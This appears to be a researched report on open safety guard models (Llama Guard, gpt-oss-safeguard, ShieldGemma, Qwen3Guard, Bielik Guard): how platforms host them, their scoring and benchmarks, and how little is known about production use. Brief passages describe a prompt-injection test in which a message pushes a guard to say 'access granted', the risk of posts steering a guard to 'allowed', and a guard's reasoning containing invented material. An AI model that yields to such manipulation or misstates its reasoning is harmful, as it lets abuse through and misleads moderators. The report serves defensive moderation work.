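Couchbase, a database company, hosts models through its Capella Model Service. According to Couchbase's *Configure Guardrails and Security*, the service uses NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B to check prompts and answers, and blocks unsafe content. Customers pick the categories and can write their own definitions of what is unsafe. A separate NVIDIA model checks for jailbreaks and gives each text a score between −1 and 1. Customers can change the cut-off, which is 0.75 by default.

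Red Hat leaves much more to the customer. Its OpenShift AI platform runs models on a cluster of servers that the customer manages. *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026) completes a three-part guide to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open software for adding checks to a chatbot. The reader designs a configuration on a local machine, tests it against large datasets of risky prompts and then deploys it to the cluster. This suits a company with its own platform engineers, but for a two-person team it's hardly easier than running a guard from scratch.

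Groq sells fast access to open models. It has hosted guards that customers call like any other model, so customers have to write the code that sends each message to the guard and acts on the label. Groq's *Model Deprecation* shows that it withdrew Llama Guard 3 8B in June 2025 in favour of Llama Guard 4, then withdrew Llama Guard 4 in March 2026 in favour of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

| Feature | Guard | What it checks | What the customer must do | Latest known status |
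|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Guardrails | Llama Guard 3 8B, Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompts, answers or both | Enable it and choose an action for each category | Offered in August 2026 |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Llama Guard 3 in the beta | Prompts | Buy an Enterprise add-on and write rules | Offered in November 2026 |
| Snowflake Cortex Guard | Llama Guard 2 at launch | Answers | Add a setting to each call | Launched in July 2024 |
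| Snowflake Cortex AI Guardrails | Not named | Text returned by agents' tools | Enable it for the account | Offered in 2026 |
| Couchbase Capella | Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B | Prompts and answers | Configure it for the model | Offered, date unclear |
| Red Hat OpenShift AI | Depends on the customer's configuration | Depends on the customer's configuration | Build, test and deploy a configuration | Guide from September 2026 |
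| Groq | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whatever the customer sends | Write code that calls the guard | Recommended since early 2026 |

None of these features appears to protect an application whose deployer has done nothing.

### How many customers turn the filters on

The companies' published material shows that they have integrated Llama Guard, but not whether customers use it. There seems to be no published usage figure for any of these platforms. The companies could probably produce one, since Cloudflare and Snowflake charge for the checks and Snowflake gives each customer a history of their scans.

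In its announcement of AI Security for Apps, Cloudflare names one interested customer, Newfold Digital, which operates the web hosts Bluehost and HostGator. But Newfold's architect says the company looks forward to using the product, so it may not have been using it yet. Cloudflare also says its network handles traffic from roughly 20% of the web, but the share of sites with the AI filter is surely far smaller. Radwan and Deschamps report extensive load tests, but these simulated the traffic Cloudflare expected.

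The clearest statement about production use dates from February 2024, when the model host OctoAI (2024) wrote that its customers were using the first Llama Guard to detect unsafe prompts and chats. OctoAI named no customers and gave no figures, and it was promoting its own service.

OctoAI was also building a system to run Llama Guard over a sample of the traffic on its platform, find unsafe prompts that other filters had missed, and flag the offending accounts to its customers. This kind of check can reach careless deployers because customers don't have to opt in. But it covers only a sample and runs after the fact, so a user may already have read the harmful answer. Other hosts may run similar checks without advertising them, in which case open guards reach more deployers than the product pages suggest.

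### Why a platform keeps an old guard

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and most of the main guard families have had new releases since. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* named it as the model behind Guardrails in 2025 and warned that the model might change. Llama Guard 3 was still listed in August 2026, and Releasebot's copy of the gateway changelog has no Guardrails entry between then and early November. Guardrails has probably used the same model since its launch.

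Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) listed 18 models for retirement on 30 May 2026, including several ordinary Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 chat models but not Llama Guard 3. Cloudflare presumably kept Llama Guard 3 because Guardrails and the firewall depended on it. Simple neglect is possible but doesn't fit the evidence very well, because Cloudflare had gone through its catalogue.

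The newer guards also have limited benefits for Guardrails. Groq promoted Llama Guard 4 for handling images as well as text, but Guardrails checks only text. Llama Guard 4 is also 50% larger than Llama Guard 3 8B, which already adds half a second of delay. gpt-oss-safeguard is larger still and writes out its reasoning before it answers. But size can't fully explain why Guardrails hasn't switched to a newer guard, because the smallest Qwen3Guard has less than a tenth of Llama Guard 3's parameters.

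Replacing a guard model can also upset customers who were content with the old one. They chose which categories to block or ignore partly based on what the old model flagged. A replacement with a better average score would still flag different messages, and some customers would see new false alarms. If it also used different categories, their settings might stop working, as some firewall rules did in October. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Red Hat's existing guardrails with a newer type of classifier on safety performance, cost and latency. A platform would need to make a similar comparison before switching, and then help its customers through the change.

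Groq leaves most of that work to its customers. It gave them 28 days' notice before it withdrew Llama Guard 3 and 23 days before it withdrew Llama Guard 4. Groq automatically redirects requests for some retired models, but requests for the rest return errors. Customers who move to gpt-oss-safeguard must also supply a written policy. If a developer missed Groq's email and their application treats a failed check as a pass, its filter could have stopped working on 5 March 2026 while the chatbot kept running. An equally inattentive customer of Cloudflare's gateway would still have had Llama Guard 3.

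## gpt-oss-safeguard and the trust-and-safety teams around ROOST

Unlike Llama Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't come with a list of what counts as harmful, so a deployer has to write one before using it. Trust-and-safety teams, who decide what people may post on a platform and deal with posts that break the rules, write such lists as part of their job. OpenAI tested the model with specialists in this field before releasing it in October 2025, and worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that gives away moderation software. There is good evidence that people in the field have tried the model, but very little evidence that any of them run it on live traffic.

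### A three-line policy and one borderline message

gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a policy and the text to classify. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a label. Llama Guard, even with rewritten categories, gives its verdict without working through the rules first.

Suppose the moderators of a gaming forum want to find posts that promote cheating. They might write this policy:

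1. A post breaks the rules if it offers, requests or links to software that gives a player an unfair advantage.
2. Players may complain about cheaters and discuss how to catch them.
3. Answer "violation" or "allowed", and name the rule that decided it.

A player then posts, "Third loss tonight to a guy who can see through walls. What is he even running? Asking for a friend." A filter for the word "cheat" would not flag this. The guard has to classify a post that contains both a complaint, which rule 2 allows, and a question that may be a request for the software. It might return "violation, rule 1" on the grounds that people who ask "for a friend" usually want the thing themselves. It could just as reasonably return "allowed", because the policy doesn't cover someone who only asks what a program is called.

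The moderators can read the reasoning, notice the gap and add a line to rule 1 about asking for the names of cheats, which applies from the next post. With a traditional classifier, they would have to collect new examples and retrain it. OpenAI therefore recommends the model for harms that are new or changing, for subjects too nuanced for a small classifier, and for developers who have too few examples to train one.

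OpenAI had already built an internal tool of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, by training a model on labelling tasks and rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of the same approach. Deployers can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. To make the model stricter, they would normally rewrite the policy, whereas a Llama Guard user could lower the score threshold.

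The written reasoning is useful but not fully reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. If the forum's moderators relied on it, they could rewrite a rule that had nothing to do with the verdict.

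### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's main test was hard because it gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time. A model can score this low and still be accurate on individual policies. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that got each policy right 93% of the time would score about the same.

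OpenAI also used two public datasets, its own 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which consists of messages people sent to an open-source chatbot. It reports F1 scores for both.

| Model | Every policy right | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
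| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The last two rows are the general-purpose models that OpenAI trained further to make the guards. The extra training added 12 to 14 points on the main test and less on the public sets. Even the smaller guard slightly beat GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger reasoning model from 2025, on the main test, though both guards trailed it on ToxicChat.

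The 20b version matched or beat the 120b on both public test sets, so a small team loses little by choosing it. It also fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, while OpenAI says the 120b needs an H100, an expensive data-centre chip.

These scores probably overstate how well the model would perform for a small deployer. On the public sets, OpenAI used its own internal policies or a prompt adapted from them, and it has years of practice writing policies. A forum owner's first draft would likely do worse. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers with complex risks may want to train one.

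Two other results in the report are relevant to moderation, although OpenAI ran the tests in an ordinary chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the guards. In one test, a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The 20b guard resisted in 51% of cases, down from 64% for the model it came from. The test didn't measure how often a forum post could get the guard to answer "allowed", but some of the strangers whose text the guard reads will try to do this.

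At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 81.9% on translated general-knowledge questions in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. OpenAI didn't test how well the model applies a policy in either language.

### ROOST and its model community

ROOST is a US public charity whose founding president is Camille François, a professor at Columbia University, and whose chief technology officer is Vinay Rao, according to its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. Hugging Face is a founding member. OpenAI backs ROOST and collaborates with it, and calls itself a longstanding supporter in a statement published by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse images. ROOST is therefore well informed about OpenAI's safety tools but not independent of the company.

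ROOST's two main software projects, Osprey and Coop, do different jobs from a guard model and can run without gpt-oss-safeguard, so using either one doesn't make a company a user of the guard. Osprey, which Discord first built for its own platform, applies a company's rules to events as they happen. Coop is a review console where moderators work through queues of flagged content, record decisions and handle appeals.

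ROOST's link to open guards is the ROOST Model Community, which opened the day OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. It is a public repository and discussion group where safety staff compare models and report problems to the developers. It has since added models from other companies, including a Roblox classifier that detects personal information.

On 8 December 2025, ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face held a one-day hackathon in San Francisco. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reports 75 participants from companies, universities and non-profits. Teams refined their own policies, tested the models or built prototypes. One project looked for signs of distress in transcribed voice recordings, and another drafted help for staff who handle appeals. A third tested policies and prompts in languages other than English for humanitarian work, which partly addresses the gap in OpenAI's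 own tests. Another team gave the model controversial statements without a policy to see which ones it would label good.

Such projects show that people outside OpenAI could get the model working on problems they cared about, but not that anyone kept using it after that day. Chang and colleagues also cite more than 40,000 monthly downloads for gpt-oss-safeguard, and 90.5 million for the Falcons AI nudity filter, as signs of how much builders need safety models. Because of how Hugging Face counts downloads, neither number is a good measure of how many builders there are.

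### Speed, routing and PolicyLM

gpt-oss-safeguard needs so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on everything a platform publishes. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, the company used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

OpenAI has two ways around this. It can show the user the content immediately, check it in the background, and intervene later if something is wrong. It can also run a small, fast classifier first. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI's small classifiers pick out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then reads only those items.

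Suppose a forum gets 100,000 messages a day and gpt-oss-safeguard takes three seconds to check each one. Checking them one after another would take 83 hours. A server can process many messages at once, but the forum still has to pay for the computation. If a small classifier passes on only the 2% that look suspicious, gpt-oss-safeguard checks 2,000 messages, which is 100 minutes of processing. However, it can't catch harmful messages that the first classifier misses. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful messages that reach it, the two together catch 81%, so the first stage needs high recall even if that means many false alarms.

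Many small teams don't want to do the engineering needed to set up and connect two models. A newer kind of guard may spare them some of that work. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces PolicyLM-1.7B, an open model from Musubi, a company that sells moderation tools. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it reads the deployer's policy, but it gives each category a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing out its reasoning. It scores every category in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live chat. The forum's moderators could use these scores to set a threshold again, but they would no longer get an explanation.

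In October 2026, alongside PolicyLM, ROOST and Musubi published a guide to choosing open safety models. It advises teams to compare models on accuracy under their own policy, cost at their scale, speed, and how easily they can steer the model when the policy changes. It also covers when to pass a message from a small model to a larger one, how to set thresholds, and when a single model is the better choice. Musubi has an obvious interest in a guide that shows where PolicyLM fits, but the advice to test on one's own policy is sound whichever model performs best. The two organisations also scheduled a workshop for 27 October where participants could run their own policies through several models and see where the results differed.

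### Who has tested or run gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI names four early testers: ROOST, Discord, the consultancy Tomoro, and SafetyKit, which sells automated content review. Rao says that in ROOST's testing the model was skilful at understanding different policies and explaining itself. In its announcement, OpenAI gives no results from the other three and doesn't say that any of the four later used the model in a product.

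It is also unclear whether OpenAI uses gpt-oss-safeguard in production. At launch, ROOST described it as a moderation model "currently used in some of the most consequential products for safety", but this seems to confuse two models. OpenAI says its products use Safety Reasoner, which scored almost six points higher than gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on the main test.

Several companies make gpt-oss-safeguard available. Besides Groq, Gcore rents out the larger version, as described in *Deploy GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B for enterprise AI safety and content moderation*, and Microsoft's Azure catalogue carries OpenAI's description of the smaller one. Mozilla.ai has added the model to its wrapper for guard models, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, so developers who already use the wrapper can switch to it with little work. Availability alone doesn't show how many customers use the model.

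The University of California, San Diego comes closest to production use. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, part of the documentation for the university's AI service, shows developers how to check a request against a policy before it reaches the main model. The sample policy catches requests for passwords or secret keys. The documentation gives gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as the "production model ID", but the model is not on the service's public list, and developers need an access key that includes it. The university appears to run the guard for approved developers, but it is unclear whether any campus application sends it real messages or blocks any as a result.

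| Organisation | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ROOST | Launch partner and early tester | OpenAI, ROOST |
| Hugging Face | Launch partner, host of the weights and the hackathon | Chang and colleagues |
| Discord, SafetyKit, Tomoro | Early testers | OpenAI |
| Hackathon teams | Testers | Chang and colleagues |
| Groq, Gcore, Microsoft | Hosts | Groq's notices, Gcore, Azure's catalogue |
| Mozilla.ai | Maker of a wrapper that supports the model | Mozilla.ai's documentation |
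| UC San Diego | Host for approved developers, possible production user | Triton AI |

None of these entries confirms a production user. There is good evidence that the model is available and has been tested, and some that it has been integrated into other tools, but none that it is used for enforcement. Use may well be wider than these entries show, because trust-and-safety teams often don't disclose their methods, partly to keep abusers from studying them. Discord, for example, could be running the model today without having disclosed it.

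### Ready-made policies for teenagers

In March 2026, OpenAI tried to take some of the policy-writing off developers' hands. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies that a developer can paste into gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. They cover six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
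- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- goods and services with an age limit

OpenAI wrote them with advice from Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, and everyone.ai, a group that works on children and AI. OpenAI argues that even experienced teams struggle to turn a goal such as "protect teenagers" into rules precise enough for a model to apply, which may leave gaps in protection or lead to filters that block too much. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that "many times, developers are starting from scratch".

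The policies help someone like the maker of a homework app, who knows that diet advice can hurt a 14-year-old but has never had to define what counts as healthy eating. The developer still has to run the model, decide what happens to a flagged message and test the rules on the app's own conversations. An app with users of all ages must also either tell teenagers from adults or apply the teenage rules to everyone, including the ban on romantic roleplay that adults might otherwise be allowed. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and tells developers to adapt them.

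It is hard to say whether small developers have adopted the policies. OpenAI published its announcement alongside them, too early to report any use. The announcement mentions that everyone.ai was inspired to write its own policy on chatbots that encourage exclusivity and over-reliance, which adds a policy but isn't a deployment. Later use would be hard to trace, because a developer can copy the text into a private application without telling OpenAI or ROOST.

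### The child-abuse image classifier

OpenAI announced its newest safety classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. The classifier estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and gives a separate signal for images that AI may have generated. It is free, but organisations must apply to OpenAI for access and, once approved, send images through the company's API. Because they can't download the classifier, it is a substitute for an open guard model rather than an example of one.

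According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the main condition for approval is that an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. NCMEC also helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier. Coop is free and has both functions, and OpenAI connected the classifier to it at launch. OpenAI's general moderation service has no such condition, but OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected CSAM to it.

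The classifier complements hash matching, an older method that compares an image with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Hash matching can't recognise an image that nobody has reported before, and generative AI can produce any number of such images.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which hosts AI image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

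The three results are difficult to compare because they measure different things. The fal figure is precision, but only for the classifier's highest-confidence flags. The SafetyKit figure is recall for one kind of material. The invideo AI figure depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier, but it does describe enforcement against users, which is missing from the public record on gpt-oss-safeguard.

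OpenAI also estimated how the classifier would do on images that users had uploaded to its own services. It would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. If, for example, the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, and reviewers would look at about 420 innocent images instead of 900. These starting numbers are invented, but precision would nearly double with any others.

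OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, and ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card shows that the main signal caught only about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged "Black", compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups tested (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). ROOST adds that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

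François co-wrote the Rodriguez article, so its praise for OpenAI's openness comes partly from an organisation that OpenAI supports. The argument is still reasonable. Other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, and a platform that knows about the gap can at least lower its threshold or send more images to reviewers.

### Free tools and the staff to use them

ROOST argues for open tools by pointing out that a small group of companies sends most of the reports that child-safety hotlines receive, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It thinks many of these providers would act if they could, and blames expensive classifiers, obscure application processes and the cost of building a review system. It argues that if laws became stricter without better tools, only large incumbents could comply.

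Coop and gpt-oss-safeguard remove some of these obstacles, since a company no longer has to buy a moderation console or gather thousands of labelled examples before it can enforce its own rules. But many of the silent providers may not be checking what is on their servers, and a company that would rather not know has no reason to apply for a classifier. ROOST speaks of a "coalition of the willing", which by definition leaves out careless deployers.

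The staff time that willing teams need depends on the type of harm. The gaming forum can let gpt-oss-safeguard hide posts automatically, without anyone reading every flag, and accept that it will sometimes hide a harmless one. Its owner needs an afternoon to write the rules, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and more time to test them on old posts.

Companies can't take this shortcut with child abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline, write down who handles urgent cases, keep records for the police, and train the people who review images. It also recommends a well-being programme for these reviewers, and says that a company doesn't need a large safety team to begin. That is probably true, but if a three-person company makes an AI photo editor and installs Coop, one of the three still has to look at the flagged images.

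## ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard: how they work and who is known to run them

Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard come with their own definitions of harm, so a deployer can start without writing a policy. Several companies host them, and researchers use them regularly. But few deployers have publicly said they run either one on live traffic, and the clearest case is Alibaba itself.

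### ShieldGemma's yes-or-no question

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a guard that checks one rule at a time. The application gives the model a message and a single policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the message violates it. The prompt tells the model to start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The application then looks up the probability of each word and combines them into a score:

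$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

*LL* is the logarithm of the word's probability, and *T* and *α* are settings that make the score more or less cautious. In its tests, Google set *T* to 1 and *α* to 0, so the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Raising *α* to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.70, and raising *T* to 2 instead lowers it to about 0.63. Both changes pull the score towards 0.5, so a deployer who changes either setting has to choose the threshold again.

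In BentoML's tutorial *LLM safety*, a user asks for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". ShieldGemma scores the request 0.755, and the application rejects it because the score is above the threshold of 0.6.

ShieldGemma scores each policy separately, so a deployer can be strict about harassment and relaxed about sexual content. But checking four policies takes four queries, whereas Llama Guard covers its whole taxonomy in one. Running more checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of four checks wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, almost 8% of harmless messages would be flagged at least once.

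The smallest ShieldGemma model (2B) performs nearly as well as the largest (27B). On Google's own test prompts, they scored 0.887 and 0.883, respectively, on a measure that covers all thresholds. The larger models did slightly better on outside test sets, but a small team would probably not notice the difference.

Google reported that ShieldGemma beat the first Llama Guard on public benchmarks. In Alibaba's later tests, published in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, ShieldGemma 9B did worse than Llama Guard 3 8B, with an average F1 of 70.4 on English prompts against 79.4. ShieldGemma's narrow coverage may explain part of the gap. Google's *Model Page* lists four kinds of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), and none clearly covers fraud or hacking.

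### The image version, and no update since

ShieldGemma 2 applies the same formula to images. It has built-in policies on sexual content, dangerous content and violence. Deployers can write others, though Google DeepMind didn't train it specifically for those. Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends it as an input filter for models that read images and an output filter for models that generate them.

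On Google DeepMind's own test images, the model's recall was about 90% or higher for all three policies. Precision ranged from 80.3% for violence to 95.6% for dangerous content, but between a third and two-thirds of the test images were harmful. Precision would be much lower on most live services, where harmful images are rarer. Google DeepMind also warns that the model isn't designed to catch innocent pictures made harmful by the words printed on them, which could be a serious gap for a site full of memes.

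As of July 2026, Google DeepMind listed no newer version of ShieldGemma, and Google had last updated the text models in August and September 2024.

### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard classifies messages as "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", where "controversial" means the right label depends on the context or the deployer's policy. It also names a category of harm and, when it checks an answer, reports whether the main model refused the request.

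To find controversial examples, Alibaba split its training data in half. It trained two models on each half, one that leaned towards "safe" and one that leaned towards "unsafe", then used both to label the other half. It marked an example as controversial when the two models disagreed.

If a user asks a chatbot to write a scene in which a character buys a gun illegally, Qwen3Guard might label the request controversial. A homework helper for children can treat that label as unsafe and block the request, which Alibaba calls strict mode. A fiction-writing app can treat it as safe, which is loose mode. If Qwen3Guard labels 200 of a service's daily messages controversial and 100 unsafe, strict mode blocks 300 and loose mode blocks 100. A deployer could also block the 100 unsafe messages and have someone read the 200 controversial ones.

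Which mode works better depends on how strictly the deployer defines harm. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the 8B model had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, the model scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

This flexibility also makes Alibaba's headline results higher than a deployer should expect. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B model an average of 90.0 on English prompts, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older 7B guard. A deployer can pick the better mode only after testing both on its own traffic.

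Wang and Li (2025), whose paper *OpenGuardrails* introduces a rival guard, object that Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is all-or-nothing and raises the cost of human review. They prefer a numerical score with an adjustable threshold. The cost objection applies only to deployers who choose to review controversial messages. The all-or-nothing objection is also too strong, because Qwen3Guard assigns these messages a category, so a deployer could block controversial sexual content and allow controversial politics with a few lines of code.

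As Wang and Li point out, Qwen3Guard's standard output is one of three labels, with no score, so a deployer can choose between only two cut-offs. But a developer could probably compute a score from the probabilities of the labels, much as LuisVasquezBSC did for Llama Guard 3.

### Judging an answer while the model writes it

Qwen3Guard comes in two variants. The generative one, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads a complete prompt or answer and generates its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard-Stream has two small classifiers attached to the top of the network, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. The answer classifier labels each token as it arrives, so the application can stop the answer partway through. In Alibaba's tests, an answer counted as flagged only when two tokens in a row were labeled unsafe or controversial, which prevents a single such token from ending a conversation.

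A deployer could imitate this with the generative variant by rechecking the answer every 32 tokens, but the guard would have to reprocess the answer from the beginning each time. For a 320-token answer, it would process 1,760 tokens over ten checks, while the streaming variant would process 320.

The streaming variant is about two points less accurate on average because it classifies each token before the rest of the text is available. In about 86% of the harmful answers in Alibaba's test, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm. It did worse when the main model's written reasoning came before the answer, detecting the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

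The streaming variant is also harder to set up. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard-Stream* notes that the variant's classifiers load as remote code, so the deployer's machine must run a program supplied with the weights. Some companies forbid this. The application must also pass each token to the guard as the main model produces it, which is more work than sending finished text to a hosted service.

### Language as a reason to choose a guard

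Alibaba Cloud lists 119 supported languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, including eight varieties of Arabic. Cloudflare lists eight languages for Llama Guard 3, with neither Chinese nor Arabic among them, and Google offers the ShieldGemma text models only in English. For a company with users in Cairo or Jakarta, language coverage may matter more than average scores on English benchmarks.

Qwen3Guard's list of 119 supported languages doesn't show how well the model works in each one. Alibaba translated its training examples into 15 additional languages, so support for most of the 119 probably comes from the general ability of the underlying Qwen3 model. Chinese and English make up almost half of the generative variant's training data.

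Alibaba tested several guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The table shows F1 scores, and the last column is an average over 30 less common languages.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B, strict | 90.2 | 85.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
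| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

In strict mode, Qwen3Guard is far ahead in every column. In loose mode, the 8B model's score drops by 17 points in English and by 40 in the less common languages, where it falls slightly behind Llama Guard 3. A deployer who uses loose mode for users in those languages would get much less protection than they might expect from the list of supported languages.

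Llama Guard 3's scores are low but vary little between languages, and are almost as low in English as in Arabic. Its main problem on this test is therefore probably that it defines harm differently from the test. On a separate test of harmful answers, it scored 69.7 in English and 62.6 in Arabic, so the guard can still be of some use in a language missing from its list of supported languages.

Companies may also choose a guard from a particular country for how it handles political content. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which it defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. On Alibaba's private set of such prompts in Chinese, the 8B model scored 88.6 in strict mode, compared with 19.8 for Llama Guard 3. A chatbot company in China may need that category even if a French one doesn't want it. In *Safety first*, the French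 hosting company OVHcloud warns its customers that a Chinese developer's idea of toxic content may differ from theirs, and suggests ignoring some categories if necessary.

### Bielik Guard, a Polish alternative

Alibaba lists Polish among the languages Qwen3Guard supports, but a Polish group built its own guard. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) argue that large multilingual guards may be impractical for deployers with little hardware, and that slang and idiom affect what counts as harmful. They released two small classifiers, with 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters.

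More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, some taken from anonymised prompts to Polish chatbots. Each text got seven or eight ratings on average. Wróbel and colleagues trained the guard to predict the share of people who would put a text in each category, so a text that two-thirds of its raters called hateful has a lower target score than one that all its raters called hateful. The guard has only five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. For self-harm, the developers recommend showing the user sources of support instead of just blocking the message.

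On real user prompts, the smaller Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.65% and a false-positive rate of 0.63%. HerBERT-PL-Guard, an older Polish guard of the same size, had a precision of 31.55% and a false-positive rate of 4.70%. If both guards were tested on the same prompts, they caught about the same number of harmful ones, but the older guard raised more than seven times as many false alarms. HerBERT-PL-Guard also has a non-commercial licence, which rules it out for many companies.

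The first version of Bielik Guard flagged too much text as crime, so the developers raised the threshold. This helped keep the false-alarm rate low, but the smaller model's recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7% on a test set made up almost entirely of prompts about crime. A deployer worried about fraud or drug recipes might prefer to lower the threshold again.

Wróbel and colleagues report that Bielik Guard is in production on the project's website, where the public can give feedback on it. However, it may not be filtering messages to a chatbot there.

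### Who runs Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma

The best-documented deployment of Qwen3Guard is in Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio, which hosts Qwen and other models. Alibaba Cloud labels several of its input and output checks "Based on Qwen3Guard, recommended". To use them, a customer activates the checking service, authorises it in Model Studio and adds a short header to each request. In the documentation's example, a user asks for a plan to rob a bank, and the application receives an error instead of an answer.

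This is enforcement, but customers must opt in, and any request sent without the setting goes unfiltered, as with Snowflake's Cortex Guard. Customers pay by the token, with a minimum charge of 1,000 tokens per check, so checking a ten-word question and then its one-line answer costs as much as filtering 2,000 tokens.

Alibaba's hosted service returns dozens of labels that the open Qwen3Guard lacks, including political figures, superstition and five religions, and customers can't turn off certain "red-line" labels. The wider guardrails product combines Qwen3Guard with a second moderation model, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Benefits*. The product also connects to Alibaba's web firewall and to Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Small developers can therefore use Qwen3Guard in several ways, but Alibaba gives no customer numbers.

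According to Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, all requests to its API pass through automatic moderation, so Alibaba may also filter requests from customers who set up no moderation themselves. It is unclear whether this default filter includes Qwen3Guard.

Outside Alibaba, the evidence mostly shows only that Qwen3Guard is available. OVHcloud hosts the smallest and largest generative models, which are free during a beta phase. It reports that Qwen3Guard was the most effective guard it tested, though both sizes missed about 20% of attacks. Gcore's *Deploy Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B for advanced AI safety moderation* and FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B* advertise the largest model. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection* shows customers how to deploy a private copy of the smallest model.

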